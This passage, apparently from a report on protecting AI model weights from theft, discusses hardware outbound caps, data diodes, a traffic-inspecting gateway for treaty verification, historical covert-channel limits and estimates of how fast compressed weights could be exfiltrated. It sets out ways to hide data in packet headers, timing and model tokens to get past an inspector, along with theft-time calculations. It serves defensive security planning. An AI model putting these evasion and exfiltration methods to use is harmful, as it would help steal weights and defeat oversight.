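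The company could use a protocol that acknowledges data much less often. If the receiver sent one 84-byte report for each megabyte, 1 Gbit/s of inbound data would need only about 84 kbit/s going out. One serial line can carry more than that, but the company still has to allow for the outbound capacity.

A data diode carries data in one direction only, so one that points into the enclave has no outbound capacity. Governments and industry have used data diodes for decades to protect sensitive networks. In the fibre version, a machine outside the enclave has a light source, and a machine inside has only a detector at the other end of the fibre. Many network ports won't transmit until they detect incoming light, so builders often have to feed the outer machine's detector from a second light source, also outside the enclave.

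Story and den Besten (2026) write in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that commercial diodes are found mostly in nuclear power plants and government systems for classified information, partly because they are expensive. They write that ordinary fibre-optic network equipment can do the same job. The software is harder, because a receiver that can't send anything back can't request missing packets.

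Story and den Besten wrote a small program to measure how often packets were lost. Most losses happened because the receiving program processed packets too slowly, and they often came in clusters. Story and den Besten found ways to reduce the losses on Linux and macOS without administrator rights. They also tested three existing open-source programs for one-way transfers (netcat, UDPcast and lidi) and applied their findings in their own program, pydiode.

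To recover packets that still go missing, the sender can use an error-correcting code to add spare packets in advance. The simplest code adds one spare packet to every ten. Each bit in the spare records whether the number of 1s in that position across the ten packets is odd or even. If one of the ten disappears, the receiver can work out each of its bits from the other nine and the spare. This fails if two of the eleven disappear. More powerful codes, such as Reed–Solomon codes, can add ten spare packets to a block of 100, and the receiver can rebuild the block from any 100 of the 110.

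These codes can fail when lost packets are clustered. If the receiving program stalls and misses 15 packets in a row, they may all belong to the same block, and ten spares aren't enough to replace them. The sender can avoid this by mixing packets from ten blocks, so that 15 losses in a row take at most two packets from any block. The spares add 10% to inbound traffic, which matters little on a fast link. If a file still fails to arrive intact, the receiver can request it again with a few dozen bytes over the slow link, or the sender can send every file twice.

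A diode carries data in, and a separate re-clocked link carries data out. Acknowledgements for outgoing answers travel over the inbound link, which has plenty of bandwidth, so the company can still use a protocol that checks whether every answer has arrived.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed published design for a device that intercepts, cleans and re-sends an AI data center's traffic is the Secure Gateway Device, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, April 2026). It is meant to help enforce an international agreement on AI, so the data center's operator is again the suspect. An inspector wants to be sure that the operator isn't running secret work on the chips and smuggling out the results, while the operator wants to be sure that the inspector's equipment isn't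 stealing its secrets.

The device sits inside the data center, after the point where the encryption used on the internet ends. Each packet goes through several steps:

1. The device rewrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message. It sets padding to zero and replaces certain freely chosen numbers with random ones.
2. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
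3. It holds the packet in memory and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information hidden in timing.

The inspector receives only the hashes. Later, the inspector can pick one and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks whether the result matches.

The paper shows how much data header fields can carry. If an outside customer chooses between two port numbers for each connection, each choice carries one bit, so 1,000 connections per second carry about 10 MB per day. When the data center opens the connection, it can usually choose among some 28,000 port numbers, which carries about 15 bits each time.

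The device can't fill these fields with predictable numbers, because attackers could guess them and hijack connections. But whoever picked the random numbers could hide messages in them. So the operator and the inspector each supply a random number, commit to it before seeing the other's, and combine the two, which prevents either side from steering the result alone. Each also checks the other's equipment with passive optical splitters, which send a share of the light in a fibre to a second detector. The operator can see every hash that goes to the inspector but can't change any.

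An AI company could check its own outbound cap in the same way, by putting Greenblatt's byte counters on split fibre, where they could not send anything back.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much data could still get through. With a 10-millisecond holding time on a 100 Gbit/s link, each release contains up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. An operator who varied the number of packets could signal about 19 bits per release, or roughly 1,900 bits per second. Varying the order of the packets could signal far more. If every packet belonged to a different connection, their order could carry about 11 million bits per release, or 1.1 Gbit/s. The design therefore fixes both the order and the number of packets for each connection, which leaves mainly the opening and closing of connections as a signal.

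The operator could send about 1,000 bits per day by faking hardware failures, because they can choose the token where an answer breaks off. Cankaya estimates the total hidden capacity of a well-constrained gateway at around 100 bits per second, or about 1 MB per day, but says this rough figure still needs testing against real traffic.

The largest leak is in the AI's answers. Two runs of the same model on the same question can differ slightly for technical reasons, so an inspector who reruns the computation has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest operator can use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all of the answers. Rerunning the computations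 under identical conditions would shrink the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing this is possible.

A cap and a gateway could work better together than alone. The gateway releases packets at the full speed of the link, so it doesn't limit the total rate. A cap does, but it slows stolen weights and answers alike. Suppose a company combined a 10 Mbit/s cap with the paper's checks on the answers, and each token took two bytes to send. The link would carry at most 625,000 tokens per second, and a thief who hid 0.1 bits in each would get 62,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about four years, compared with nine days for a thief who used the whole link and ignored the risk of being caught.

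### Which parts exist

Anyone can buy the serial chips, optocouplers and crystals for a basic slow link, which cost a few dollars or less. Data diodes are also on sale, and several companies sell FPGA-based network taps, which copy traffic for inspection. Cankaya lists models from Arista and Napatech that stock exchanges and financial regulators rely on, and a German network card, the Infodas SDoT, approved for networks carrying NATO SECRET information. These products show that specialised network hardware can work at high speed in hostile settings, but they are not slow links for AI data centers.

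Other parts exist as prototypes. Story and den Besten's pydiode is a working program. Researchers have built packet-header cleaners that run on programmable switches at 100 Gbit/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that prototype taps for AI clusters have been built by the company Ulyssean and by Amodo, which makes the DPU-based limiter.

The complete Secure Gateway Device has not been built, though a Python simulation of it handled about 39 Mbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues think a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. They also want specialists in physical security and cyberattacks to try to break it.

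The hardware cap for a weight enclave is at a similar stage. The SL5 draft's control on exfiltration doesn't name a device or a type of link. In November 2025, the SL5 Task Force had outlined research projects in a preliminary paper, *SL5 Novel Recommendations*. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, suggests that people who want to help secure AI companies develop or commission such projects. The electronics for a 1 Mbit/s re-clocker are simple enough for a student project. It would take much longer to show that a particular device has no hidden fast mode and that nobody could swap it for one that does.

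## Earlier systems that limited how fast secrets could leak

Engineers were limiting slow leaks from computers decades before there were model weights to protect. Much of this work came from the US military, which wanted to handle secret and unclassified information on the same machines or on connected networks. Its engineers expected hostile programs to get in sometimes, so they tried to make sure such programs could send data out only very slowly. Cryptographers later made secrets so large that a slow leak wasn't enough to steal them.

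### The rates in the Orange Book

A computer that holds both secret and unclassified files has to stop programs that can read the secret ones from passing information to programs that can't. Even if it blocks messages and shared files, two cooperating programs can use a covert channel, which sends data through something not meant to carry it.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes a covert channel that existed in most operating systems of the time. The system numbered programs in the order they started. A spying program sent a 1 by starting a new program and a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver started one program before and one after, and checked whether their numbers were consecutive. Gligor put the channel's speed at 10 to 500 bits per second.

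The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted a slightly changed version as a standard in December 1985. The Orange Book grades systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, the highest. From class B2 upwards, developers have to search for covert channels and estimate the maximum speed of each one. A separate guideline suggests what speeds are too high.

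| Speed of the channel | The guideline's view | Data out per year | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is high | 394 MB | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 3.9 MB | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster | 0.39 MB | 2.5 million years |

The Department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally put it out.

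The Department tolerated slower channels because limiting a covert channel's speed often slows the computer for its legitimate users too, and many of the slow channels were so deep in the design that removing them would have been very expensive. Recording their use was cheaper and gave administrators a chance to catch leaks they couldn't prevent.

Gligor wrote that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". He thought the right limit depended on the secret.

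The first system processes 10,000 classified satellite images of farmland and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits, so leaking one takes roughly 200 seconds. A spy could copy less than 0.2% of the images in an hour and would need 24 days to copy them all. Gligor called this threat negligible because an audit would very probably reveal a spy who used the channel for that long. He would have allowed 10,000 bits per second or even more.

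In the second example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes, which leaves the spy most of the working day to use it. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would take longer to leak than it stays in use. The calculation is the same one that an AI company would make for its weights:

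highest safe rate = size of the secret / time it must stay secret

The two limits differ by a factor of five million, and both systems could be in the same building. For the images, Gligor also relied on somebody noticing a leak, and he assumed that losing a few images would do little harm, whereas losing a key is all or nothing, or nearly so.

Gligor's guide also explains that a channel's speed should be measured assuming ideal conditions for the spy, with no other programs running and no noise. One channel in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, worked by filling up a table of open files and then freeing a space in it. On an IBM PS/2, setting a bit took about 3 milliseconds on average, reading it took 12, and switching between the sending and receiving programs took 3 each way, for a total of 21 milliseconds per bit, or 47 bits per second. Another channel on the same machine carried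 only about half a bit per second.

Designers could slow the first channel above to almost nothing by assigning program numbers at random. They could add a delay whenever a table was full, which rarely happens unless somebody is using the table to signal. They could also blur the clock that programs see, a method called fuzzy time, which slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%. Gligor recommended making the delays adjustable so that administrators could weigh security against speed.

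An adjustable delay is a software rate limit, so it works only if the operating system can be trusted. The Orange Book assumed that it could, and treated only the applications running on it as suspect. Gligor explicitly excluded channels that only an administrator could use, because a dishonest administrator would have easier ways to leak secrets. The intruder in the SL5 draft may have an administrator's powers, so a weight enclave can use the Orange Book's method for choosing a rate but not its method for enforcing one.

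The guideline also applies to each channel separately. A system with twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second each would meet the limit of 1 bit per second while leaking 18 bits per second in total. Gligor advised considering the total when assessing a real installation. The total also matters for the links out of a weight enclave.

### The Pump

Militaries often need to move data from an unclassified network to a secret one, for example to keep a copy of an unclassified database on the secret network. Researchers call the unclassified network Low and the secret one High. Low may send anything to High, and High is supposed to send nothing back, but reliable delivery requires High to acknowledge each message. Even an acknowledgement with no content can leak information, because a hostile program in High can choose when to send it.

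Limiting acknowledgements to the Orange Book's rates would solve this but would also slow the traffic to a crawl. Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory looked for a way to keep the speed. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993), they proposed a device that sits between the networks and works like this:

1. Low sends a message, and the Pump stores it in a buffer.
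2. The Pump waits for a random time and then sends Low an acknowledgement.
3. The Pump passes the message on to High, which acknowledges it to the Pump and not to Low.
4. The Pump keeps a moving average of how long High has taken over recent messages and uses it to set the average length of the random delays.

The buffer alone would separate Low from High most of the time. But if High stops accepting messages, the buffer fills, and the Pump can't accept another message from Low until High removes one. High then controls exactly when Low gets its next acknowledgement.

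Suppose the fastest possible acknowledgement takes one millisecond. High could signal a 0 by making Low wait one millisecond and a 1 by making it wait two. The number of different messages that High can send in a given time then grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is 0.694, so the channel carries 694 bits per second. If High uses many different delays instead of two, the rate approaches 1,000 bits per second, and Kang and Moskowitz took this as the worst case:

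capacity without random delays = 1 / fastest acknowledgement time

The random delays make signalling much slower. To fill the buffer, High has to accept messages more slowly than Low sends them. But when High slows down, the moving average rises, the Pump acknowledges Low's messages more slowly, and Low can't send fast enough to fill the buffer. When nobody is cheating, the delays only match Low's speed to the speed at which High was already accepting messages, so they barely affect performance.

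Kang and Moskowitz chose random delays with no upper limit (an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but always possible). If the delay could never exceed, say, ten milliseconds, High could signal without any ambiguity by holding an acknowledgement for longer than that. They concluded that the worst case falls in proportion to the size of the buffer:

capacity with random delays = 1 / (number of messages the buffer holds × fastest acknowledgement time)

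With a one-millisecond acknowledgement, a buffer of 100 messages cuts the leak from 1,000 bits per second to 10, and a buffer of 1,000 messages cuts it to 1 bit per second, the Orange Book's limit.

Part of the argument for this bound is informal. Kang and Moskowitz analysed two strategies in which High fills the buffer, but found a third, in which High only nudges the moving average up and down, too complicated to analyse fully. They wrote that they felt the bound still held. A real Pump also has to cap the random delay, or a message could wait forever. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, later devised a way of signalling through the Pump that leaks at a steady rate if the random delays have an upper limit, but has a long-run rate of zero if they don't.

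*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to many senders and receivers, which brought new problems of fairness and congestion. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) specified it as a single box with one connection to each network and a third to an administrator's workstation. An acknowledgement is a message of zero length, so its contents can't carry information. Separate programs on each side, called wrappers, translate between the Pump and ordinary applications. The Pump's security doesn't depend on the wrappers, so users can rewrite them without re-evaluating the Pump.

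That is a good model for a hardware cap, where inspectors should have to examine only one small device, not the systems it connects. But unlike a fixed circuit, the Pump let its administrator load a new configuration while it was running, and its security depended on software that the designers planned to check with mathematical proof, simulation and testing.

The Naval Research Laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, according to *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck's slides on the project's first ten years. It was a rack-mounted box with one processor facing each network. It cost Defense Department customers $3,000, and about 60 were in use. Getting from a paper to an accredited product took more than ten years, and the slides list patient customers among the lessons.

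### One bit every T seconds

Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, objected that the Pump was very hard to analyse. They designed their Quantized Pump around a chosen limit on the leak rate. The device has a Low half and a High half, one for each network. Data goes from Low to High, and exactly one bit comes back every T seconds, which the Low half uses to decide whether to speed up or slow down. A hostile program in High therefore can't send more than 1/T bits per second, so T = 1 second meets the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second, and T = 10 seconds lowers the maximum to 0.1 bits per second.

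With so little information about how fast High is working, the device has to store more data while it adjusts. Ogurtsov and colleagues calculated the largest buffer needed for different meanings of the bit. The table applies their formulas to a case where Low sends up to 1 MB per second, the speed rises in steps of 10 KB per second, and the device returns one bit every second. The throughput figures compare each version with a simple buffer that does not try to hide High's timing.

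| Version | What the bit tells the Low half | Throughput | Largest buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Go up or down by one step | 100% | 51 MB |
| Logarithmic | Go up by one step, or down by twice the previous cut | 90% | 5.7 MB |
| Linear | Go up by one step, or stop | 45% | 1 MB |

Reducing the leak rate tenfold requires a buffer ten times as large. Even then, the basic version needs only about 500 MB, which was a lot of memory in 1997 but is very little today.

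The Quantized Pump is the closest of these systems to the re-clocking device for a weight enclave. Both guarantees come from counting signals, so they don't depend on anticipating every attack. The Quantized Pump has an easier task, though, because it needs only one bit per second.

The Navy's researchers found that a low average leak rate can still be unsafe for a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of a clock, its second in two ticks, its third in four, and so on. Its capacity, in the usual sense of a long-run average, is zero. Yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks, so its zero capacity does not protect a four-bit secret. They proposed an additional test, the "small message criterion", which covers the length of the message, how long it takes to leak and how accurately it arrives.

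Moskowitz and Kang added that capacity works well as a measure for very long files sent over a long time, and model weights are such a file. If an enclave leaked 10 bits per second through the timing of its acknowledgements, it would leak about 40 MB a year, or 0.004% of a one-terabyte model. The Navy worked for years on this kind of leak, but an AI company could ignore it as long as the enclave holds no small secrets worth stealing.

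### Data diodes

The Pump's designers accepted a small leak in return for reliable delivery, whereas a data diode leaks nothing back but is less reliable. Ogurtsov and colleagues list the diode among the simple solutions, but adding a buffer doesn't make it fully reliable, because the sender still can't detect when the buffer is full. Unless the sender keeps to a precise speed that the receiver can always handle, some data may be lost.

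Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation built an early system, Starlight, in the 1990s. It let someone at a secret workstation use an unclassified network. A one-way fibre-optic link, or data diode, carried the unclassified screen's contents to the secret workstation. In the other direction, a physical switch connected the user's keyboard and mouse to the unclassified network. The secret workstation's software had no connection to that switch, so a hostile program couldn't use it. A person had to press every key, and someone typing 60 words a minute sends about 40 bits per second.

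A serial cable makes an even simpler diode. It has separate wires for sending and receiving, so leaving out the return wire makes the link one-way. In 2006 Douglas Jones and Tom Bowersox of the University of Iowa proposed one-way serial links for elections, where the computer that adds up the votes has to send the results to the public but nobody should be able to reach it from outside. They wanted a diode simple enough for observers to inspect, and a slow link was fine because election results are small.

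Data diodes in nuclear power plants also point outwards. A rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2009 requires operators to protect safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack. The rule doesn't mention diodes, but the Commission's 2010 guidance describes a network of concentric levels, with the most important systems at the centre, and allows data to flow only outwards from the two innermost levels. Operators can propose other arrangements, but many installed data diodes to follow the guidance. Engineers in the company's offices can see the temperatures and pressures inside the plant, but an attacker who takes over the office network can't send a command back along the same link.

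The authorised direction can be slow in nuclear plants too. A plant that reports 1,000 ten-byte readings per second needs to send 10,000 bytes per second, which a serial line running at 115,200 bits per second can carry. But nuclear regulators don't need the link to be slow, because they mainly worry about what gets in, not how quickly temperature readings get out.

A data diode that only lets data out of a weight enclave would also keep attackers from sending commands in through it. But it could carry weights as easily as temperature readings, so it would have to be slow too. None of the classic uses of diodes needed a link that was both one-way and slow.

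Data diodes show how much assurance a simple device can earn. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels of assurance, and few products reach the top one, which requires formal mathematical methods. The Dutch company Fox-IT obtained a certificate at that level for its data diode because the claim to check was so simple: light can't travel backwards through a device with no light source at the far end. The claim for a fixed-rate re-clocker is nearly as simple, and evaluators could examine it in a similar way.

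### Making the secret bigger

All the systems above slow the leak, but a defender can also make the secret larger. At a conference panel in 2013, the cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested that Coca-Cola keep its secret recipe in a one-terabyte file instead of a one-kilobyte one, so that hackers would have trouble getting it out.

Extra data slows the theft of a secret only if it is needed to use the secret. If a company pads a recipe with a terabyte of junk, a thief on its computer can remove the junk before sending the recipe. Two papers at the same cryptography conference in 2006, one by Stefan Dziembowski and the other by Giovanni Di Crescenzo, Richard Lipton and Shabsi Walfish, showed how to make the extra data necessary. The second paper named the approach the bounded retrieval model.

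The model assumes that an intruder can run any program on a computer's secret data but can send out only a limited amount of the result. Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish justified the limit in two ways. A computer reads its own disk much faster than an intruder can copy data over a network, and somebody is likely to notice a very large transfer. Outbound caps for weights rest on the same two arguments, which they made 18 years before Greenblatt's post.

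Dziembowski considered two people who share a very long random key, and a virus that infects one of their computers and later disappears. To start a conversation, the two exchange random numbers that determine which parts of the long key to read, and they turn those parts into a short key for that conversation. The virus must choose what to send out before anyone picks the parts for later conversations. Dziembowski proved that if the virus sends out substantially less than the whole key, such as half, the attacker has only a negligible chance of learning anything useful about the short keys for those conversations. This holds even if the virus sends a summary computed from the long key instead of copying parts of it.

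Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish applied the idea to passwords. Normally, a thief who steals a website's password file can test billions of guesses on their own computer. In their scheme, the server also stores an enormous random file, and to check a password it must read a few places in that file, which the password determines. In a simplified example where each check needs 20 places and the thief has copied half of the file, the thief has all 20 for only about one guess in a million (2²⁰). To test the other guesses, the thief must go back to the server, which can block repeated attempts. Their proofs hold even against a thief with unlimited computing power.

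In 2016, Mihir Bellare, Daniel Kane and Phillip Rogaway published big-key encryption, a scheme meant to make the approach practical for ordinary encryption. To encrypt a message, the software picks a fresh random number, which determines several hundred positions in the big key. It reads the bits at those positions, hashes them into an ordinary short key, and encrypts the message with that key. The random number is sent with the message so that the recipient, who has the same big key, can derive the same short key. Storage is the only large requirement, because each message uses only a few hundred bits of the big key.

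Their main theorem bounds a thief's chance of guessing all the selected bits after taking a limited amount of information about the big key. How many positions the software needs to read depends on the thief's best strategy. Suppose the thief can send out one bit for every three bits of the key. If the thief sends the most common value in each group of three bits and uses it as the guess for all three, each guess is right three quarters of the time. The more obvious strategy of copying every third bit and guessing the rest is right only two thirds of the time.

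A thief who can send out half as much data as the key contains can, with the best possible summary, get each bit right about 89% of the time. But the thief needs every selected bit, and the chance of getting 760 of them right is 0.89⁷⁶⁰, or about 1 in 2¹²⁸, which cryptographers consider out of reach for any attacker. So a computer with a one-terabyte key needs to read only 760 bits of it, less than 100 bytes, to stay safe after a thief has taken 500 GB. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography.

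These papers assume a limit on how much data leaves the computer and prove what follows from it, but don't enforce it. Half of a one-terabyte key would take 46 days to leave over a 1 Mbit/s link, 11 hours over a 100 Mbit/s link, and less than a minute over a fast connection inside a data center. A hardware cap would therefore suit big-key encryption well, because it would enforce the limit that the proofs assume.

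An AI company could use the combination to protect some of its small secrets. If it encrypted its archived source code under a terabyte-sized key, a thief who copied the encrypted archive from a backup would still have to get most of the key out through the slow link. This doesn't protect code that the staff are working on, because an intruder inside the enclave can read whatever the machines there decrypt, and the decrypted code is small enough to send out in minutes. Encrypting the weights under a bigger key wouldn't make them any larger to steal either, because the chips need them in usable form to answer questions.

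### From secret keys to model weights

Gligor's method of dividing size by time also works for model weights, and it lets the defender allow a much higher leak rate. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of about 13,000 bits per second for a one-terabyte model is more than six million times the rate that Gligor thought safe for a 64-bit key. An AI company therefore doesn't need to find and slow down every leak of a few bits per second, which was the hardest part of the military's task.

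An AI company has a problem that the military didn't have, because the outbound link of a weight enclave has to deliver the model's output. Nobody's work depends on a covert channel, though slowing one down can reduce computing speed. The Pump needs to send back only acknowledgements, and a diode sends back nothing. At two bytes per token, the Orange Book's 1 bit per second would let out one token every 16 seconds, far too slow for even a single customer.

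Partial theft also has different consequences for keys and for weights. If a thief has 48 bits of an ordinary 64-bit key, only 65,536 possibilities remain, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second. Each stolen bit halves the remaining work, so the last part of a small key needs much less protection than the first. A big-key scheme, by contrast, is designed so that half the key is useless to a thief. Its designers could prove this because the key consists of random bits, which no thief can compress without losing information.

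The first half of a weight file won't run as a model. But trained weights aren't random, and a thief can send a less precise copy of all of them to get a complete model that works somewhat worse. No theorem establishes how much a thief must take before the copy becomes useful, so an AI company that wants to limit leaks to half of its model's size can't rely on Bellare, Kane and Rogaway's results for a guarantee.

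A company can also replace a big key far more easily than a model. If it suspects a thief has taken 300 GB of a one-terabyte key, it can generate another terabyte of random data in an hour or so, and the stolen part won't help the thief read anything encrypted with the new key. Training a new model takes months. Companies do replace their models regularly, and a thief would have to start again if the new model were trained from scratch. But if it is the old model with some further training, many of its weights will probably have changed only a little, and the stolen part may still be useful.

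## How low the cap must be

Gligor's rule, which divides the size of a secret by the time it must stay secret, gives a first estimate of a safe cap for model weights. For a 12 TB model that must stay secret for two years, the calculation is 96 trillion bits divided by about 63 million seconds, so the link out of the enclave may carry at most about 1.5 Mbit/s.

That estimate is too high if the thief can compress the weights or get into ten enclaves that hold the same model. It is too low if the thief can use only part of the link, or if the defenders will probably catch the theft before it is complete. A better calculation needs the size of the smallest useful copy, the share of outbound bits a thief can use, the number of enclaves leaking at once, how long the weights stay valuable, and the chance of detection per day.

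### The time-to-theft formula

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put most of these numbers into a simple model of theft from a company that sells access to a chatbot. In their scenario the thief already controls the servers but has no physical access to them. The company inspects everything that leaves, so the thief has to hide the weights inside answers to fake customer accounts. The theft then takes T days:

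T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

The thief also has to get through every one of those days unnoticed:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a model like GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the model in bits | 28.8 trillion (1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits) |
| c | Fraction of the original size that remains after compression | 1/32 |
| E | Bits the company sends to each user per day | 240,000 for text |
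| N | Number of accounts the thief controls | At most 200,000 |
| s | Share of the bits in an answer that can carry stolen data | At most 0.1 |
| p | Chance per day that the defenders notice | 0.001 |

Brown and colleagues define the compression ratio c as the compressed size divided by the original size, so 16-fold compression is c = 1/16. Their figure of 240,000 bits equals ten pages of text. They assume the thief controls at most 0.2% of 100 million daily users because they expect that using more fake accounts would be noticed. They take the value of s from earlier research that hid up to five bits in a word of text, which normally takes up about 40 bits.

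With these values the thief receives 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB. The uncompressed model would take 6,000 days to copy, with a 0.2% chance of success. The compressed model would take 188 days, with an 83% chance. If every user also received one image a day, the times would fall to 118 days for the uncompressed model and less than four for the compressed one.

A hardware cap makes the guess about fake accounts unnecessary, because all the accounts together can't receive more than the link carries:

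T = (M × c) / (R × n × s)

R is the number of bits that one enclave's link can carry per day, n is the number of enclaves leaking at once, and s is the share of each link that the thief uses. A defender who wants the cap to work even if all monitoring fails should set s to 1, which assumes the thief takes over the whole link.

### The smallest useful copy

AI companies often compress the models they run by storing each weight in 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16. They rarely go much lower, because the compressed model still has to run quickly and well. A thief can accept a copy that works badly and repair it with further training, so Brown and colleagues tested how small such a copy could be.

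Their best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model with random weights that received the same training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the training alone could not have produced the result.

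Qwen2-7B did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight and by five points even at 3 bits. But Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so it is hard to tell whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more repair.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and found that the weights still closely matched the originals on average. They didn't test whether the compressed model could answer questions, and a small average error can still badly degrade a model if it falls on the weights that matter most. Within one family of models, they found that larger models compressed with less error. If that trend continues, the models most worth stealing will be easier to compress and steal,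 because they are far larger than any in these experiments.

Other researchers have run models compressed that far. Lee and Kim, in *LittleBit-2*, compressed Llama-3 8B to 0.1 bits per weight, where its perplexity was 23.7, compared with 11.5 at 1 bit. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Gemma-3 27B at 0.1 bits averaged 47% on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 35%, so a thief who got this copy would have a working but poor model.

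*BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy drop of only 3.1% for LLaMA-2-13B compressed 20-fold. But results like this may make the copies look better than they are. *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-30B compressed to about 2 bits per weight with three existing methods. On the five multiple-choice tests that Lee and Kim used, the average score fell only from 75.9 to 72.8. When the model had to write out its own answers to mathematics, science and other problems, the average fell from 81 to about 50.

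Chen and colleagues' method does much better, but it still loses a lot at 1.5 bits per weight, or about 11-fold compression. The average score on written answers fell from 80.9 to 67.3 for Qwen3-30B and from 87.3 to 60.9 for the newer Qwen3.5-35B. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the newer model dropped from 82% to 35%. Compression may first degrade the skills that make a frontier model worth stealing. But Chen and colleagues adjusted only a small number of weights after compression, and a thief with a large training budget could probably recover more of the lost performance.

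A defender can reasonably plan for the weights to be compressed 16-fold and allow for 100-fold in case methods improve. This margin matters more for a hardware cap than for a software limit, because a link may stay in place for years while compression improves. Making the weights harder to compress doesn't yet help much. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed copy grew by only 3–10%.

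### A 12 TB model on a slow link

Lucid Computing estimates that a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable has 6 trillion weights, which take up 12 TB at 16 bits each. A company that runs the model at 8 bits keeps only 6 TB in the enclave, but the thief's compressed copy is the same size either way, because 16-fold compression from 16 bits leaves one bit per weight.

The table shows how long copying the model would take and the thief's chance of finishing, assuming the thief uses the whole link and the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each day.

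| Total outbound rate | Full copy, 12 TB | 16-fold, 750 GB | 100-fold, 120 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 1,111 days, 0.001% | 69 days, 50% | 11 days, 89% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 111 days, 33% | 7 days, 93% | 27 hours, 99% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 days, 89% | 17 hours, 99% | 3 hours, 99.9% |

A 1 Mbit/s cap looks excellent against a thief who copies the weights without compressing them, but it has no better than an even chance of stopping one who compresses them 16-fold. Compression shortens the theft proportionally, but the chance of success falls exponentially with the time the theft takes, so a modest improvement in compression can make a theft that was almost certain to fail likely to succeed.

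The 1% daily chance of detection is only an illustration, and nobody has published data for estimating the true figure. With Brown and colleagues' 0.1%, theft of the full copy at 1 Mbit/s would succeed 33% of the time, and theft of the copy 16 times smaller would succeed 93% of the time. Brown and colleagues list the assumption of a constant daily chance among their model's limitations, and it is unrealistic because detection depends on how much of the link the thief uses. A thief who fills the link leaves no room for legitimate answers, and the company would probably notice within hours. A thief who uses 5% of it might go unnoticed for a very long time.

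A defender can also choose an acceptable risk and calculate the cap from it. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the theft has to take at least 458 days to keep its chance of success below 1%. For the 750 GB copy, that means a cap of about 150 kbit/s. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the theft has to take more than 12 years and the cap falls to 15 kbit/s.

If the defender does not count on detecting the theft, the cap must make it take as long as the weights stay valuable. For one year, the cap is 3 Mbit/s for a full copy, 190 kbit/s for a copy compressed 16-fold and 30 kbit/s for one compressed 100-fold. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 comes to about 150 kbit/s for this model. At that rate, a full copy would take twenty years to get out, a copy compressed 16-fold would take 15 months and one compressed 100-fold would take 73 days.

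How long the weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants. A competitor who hopes to sell access to the model loses interest once customers can get something better elsewhere, perhaps within a year. A government that wants the model for finding flaws in software can keep using it as long as those flaws remain unfixed, whatever newer models can do. A government is also the more capable thief, so setting the cap by how often the company releases a new model seems unwise.

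### Several enclaves leaking at once

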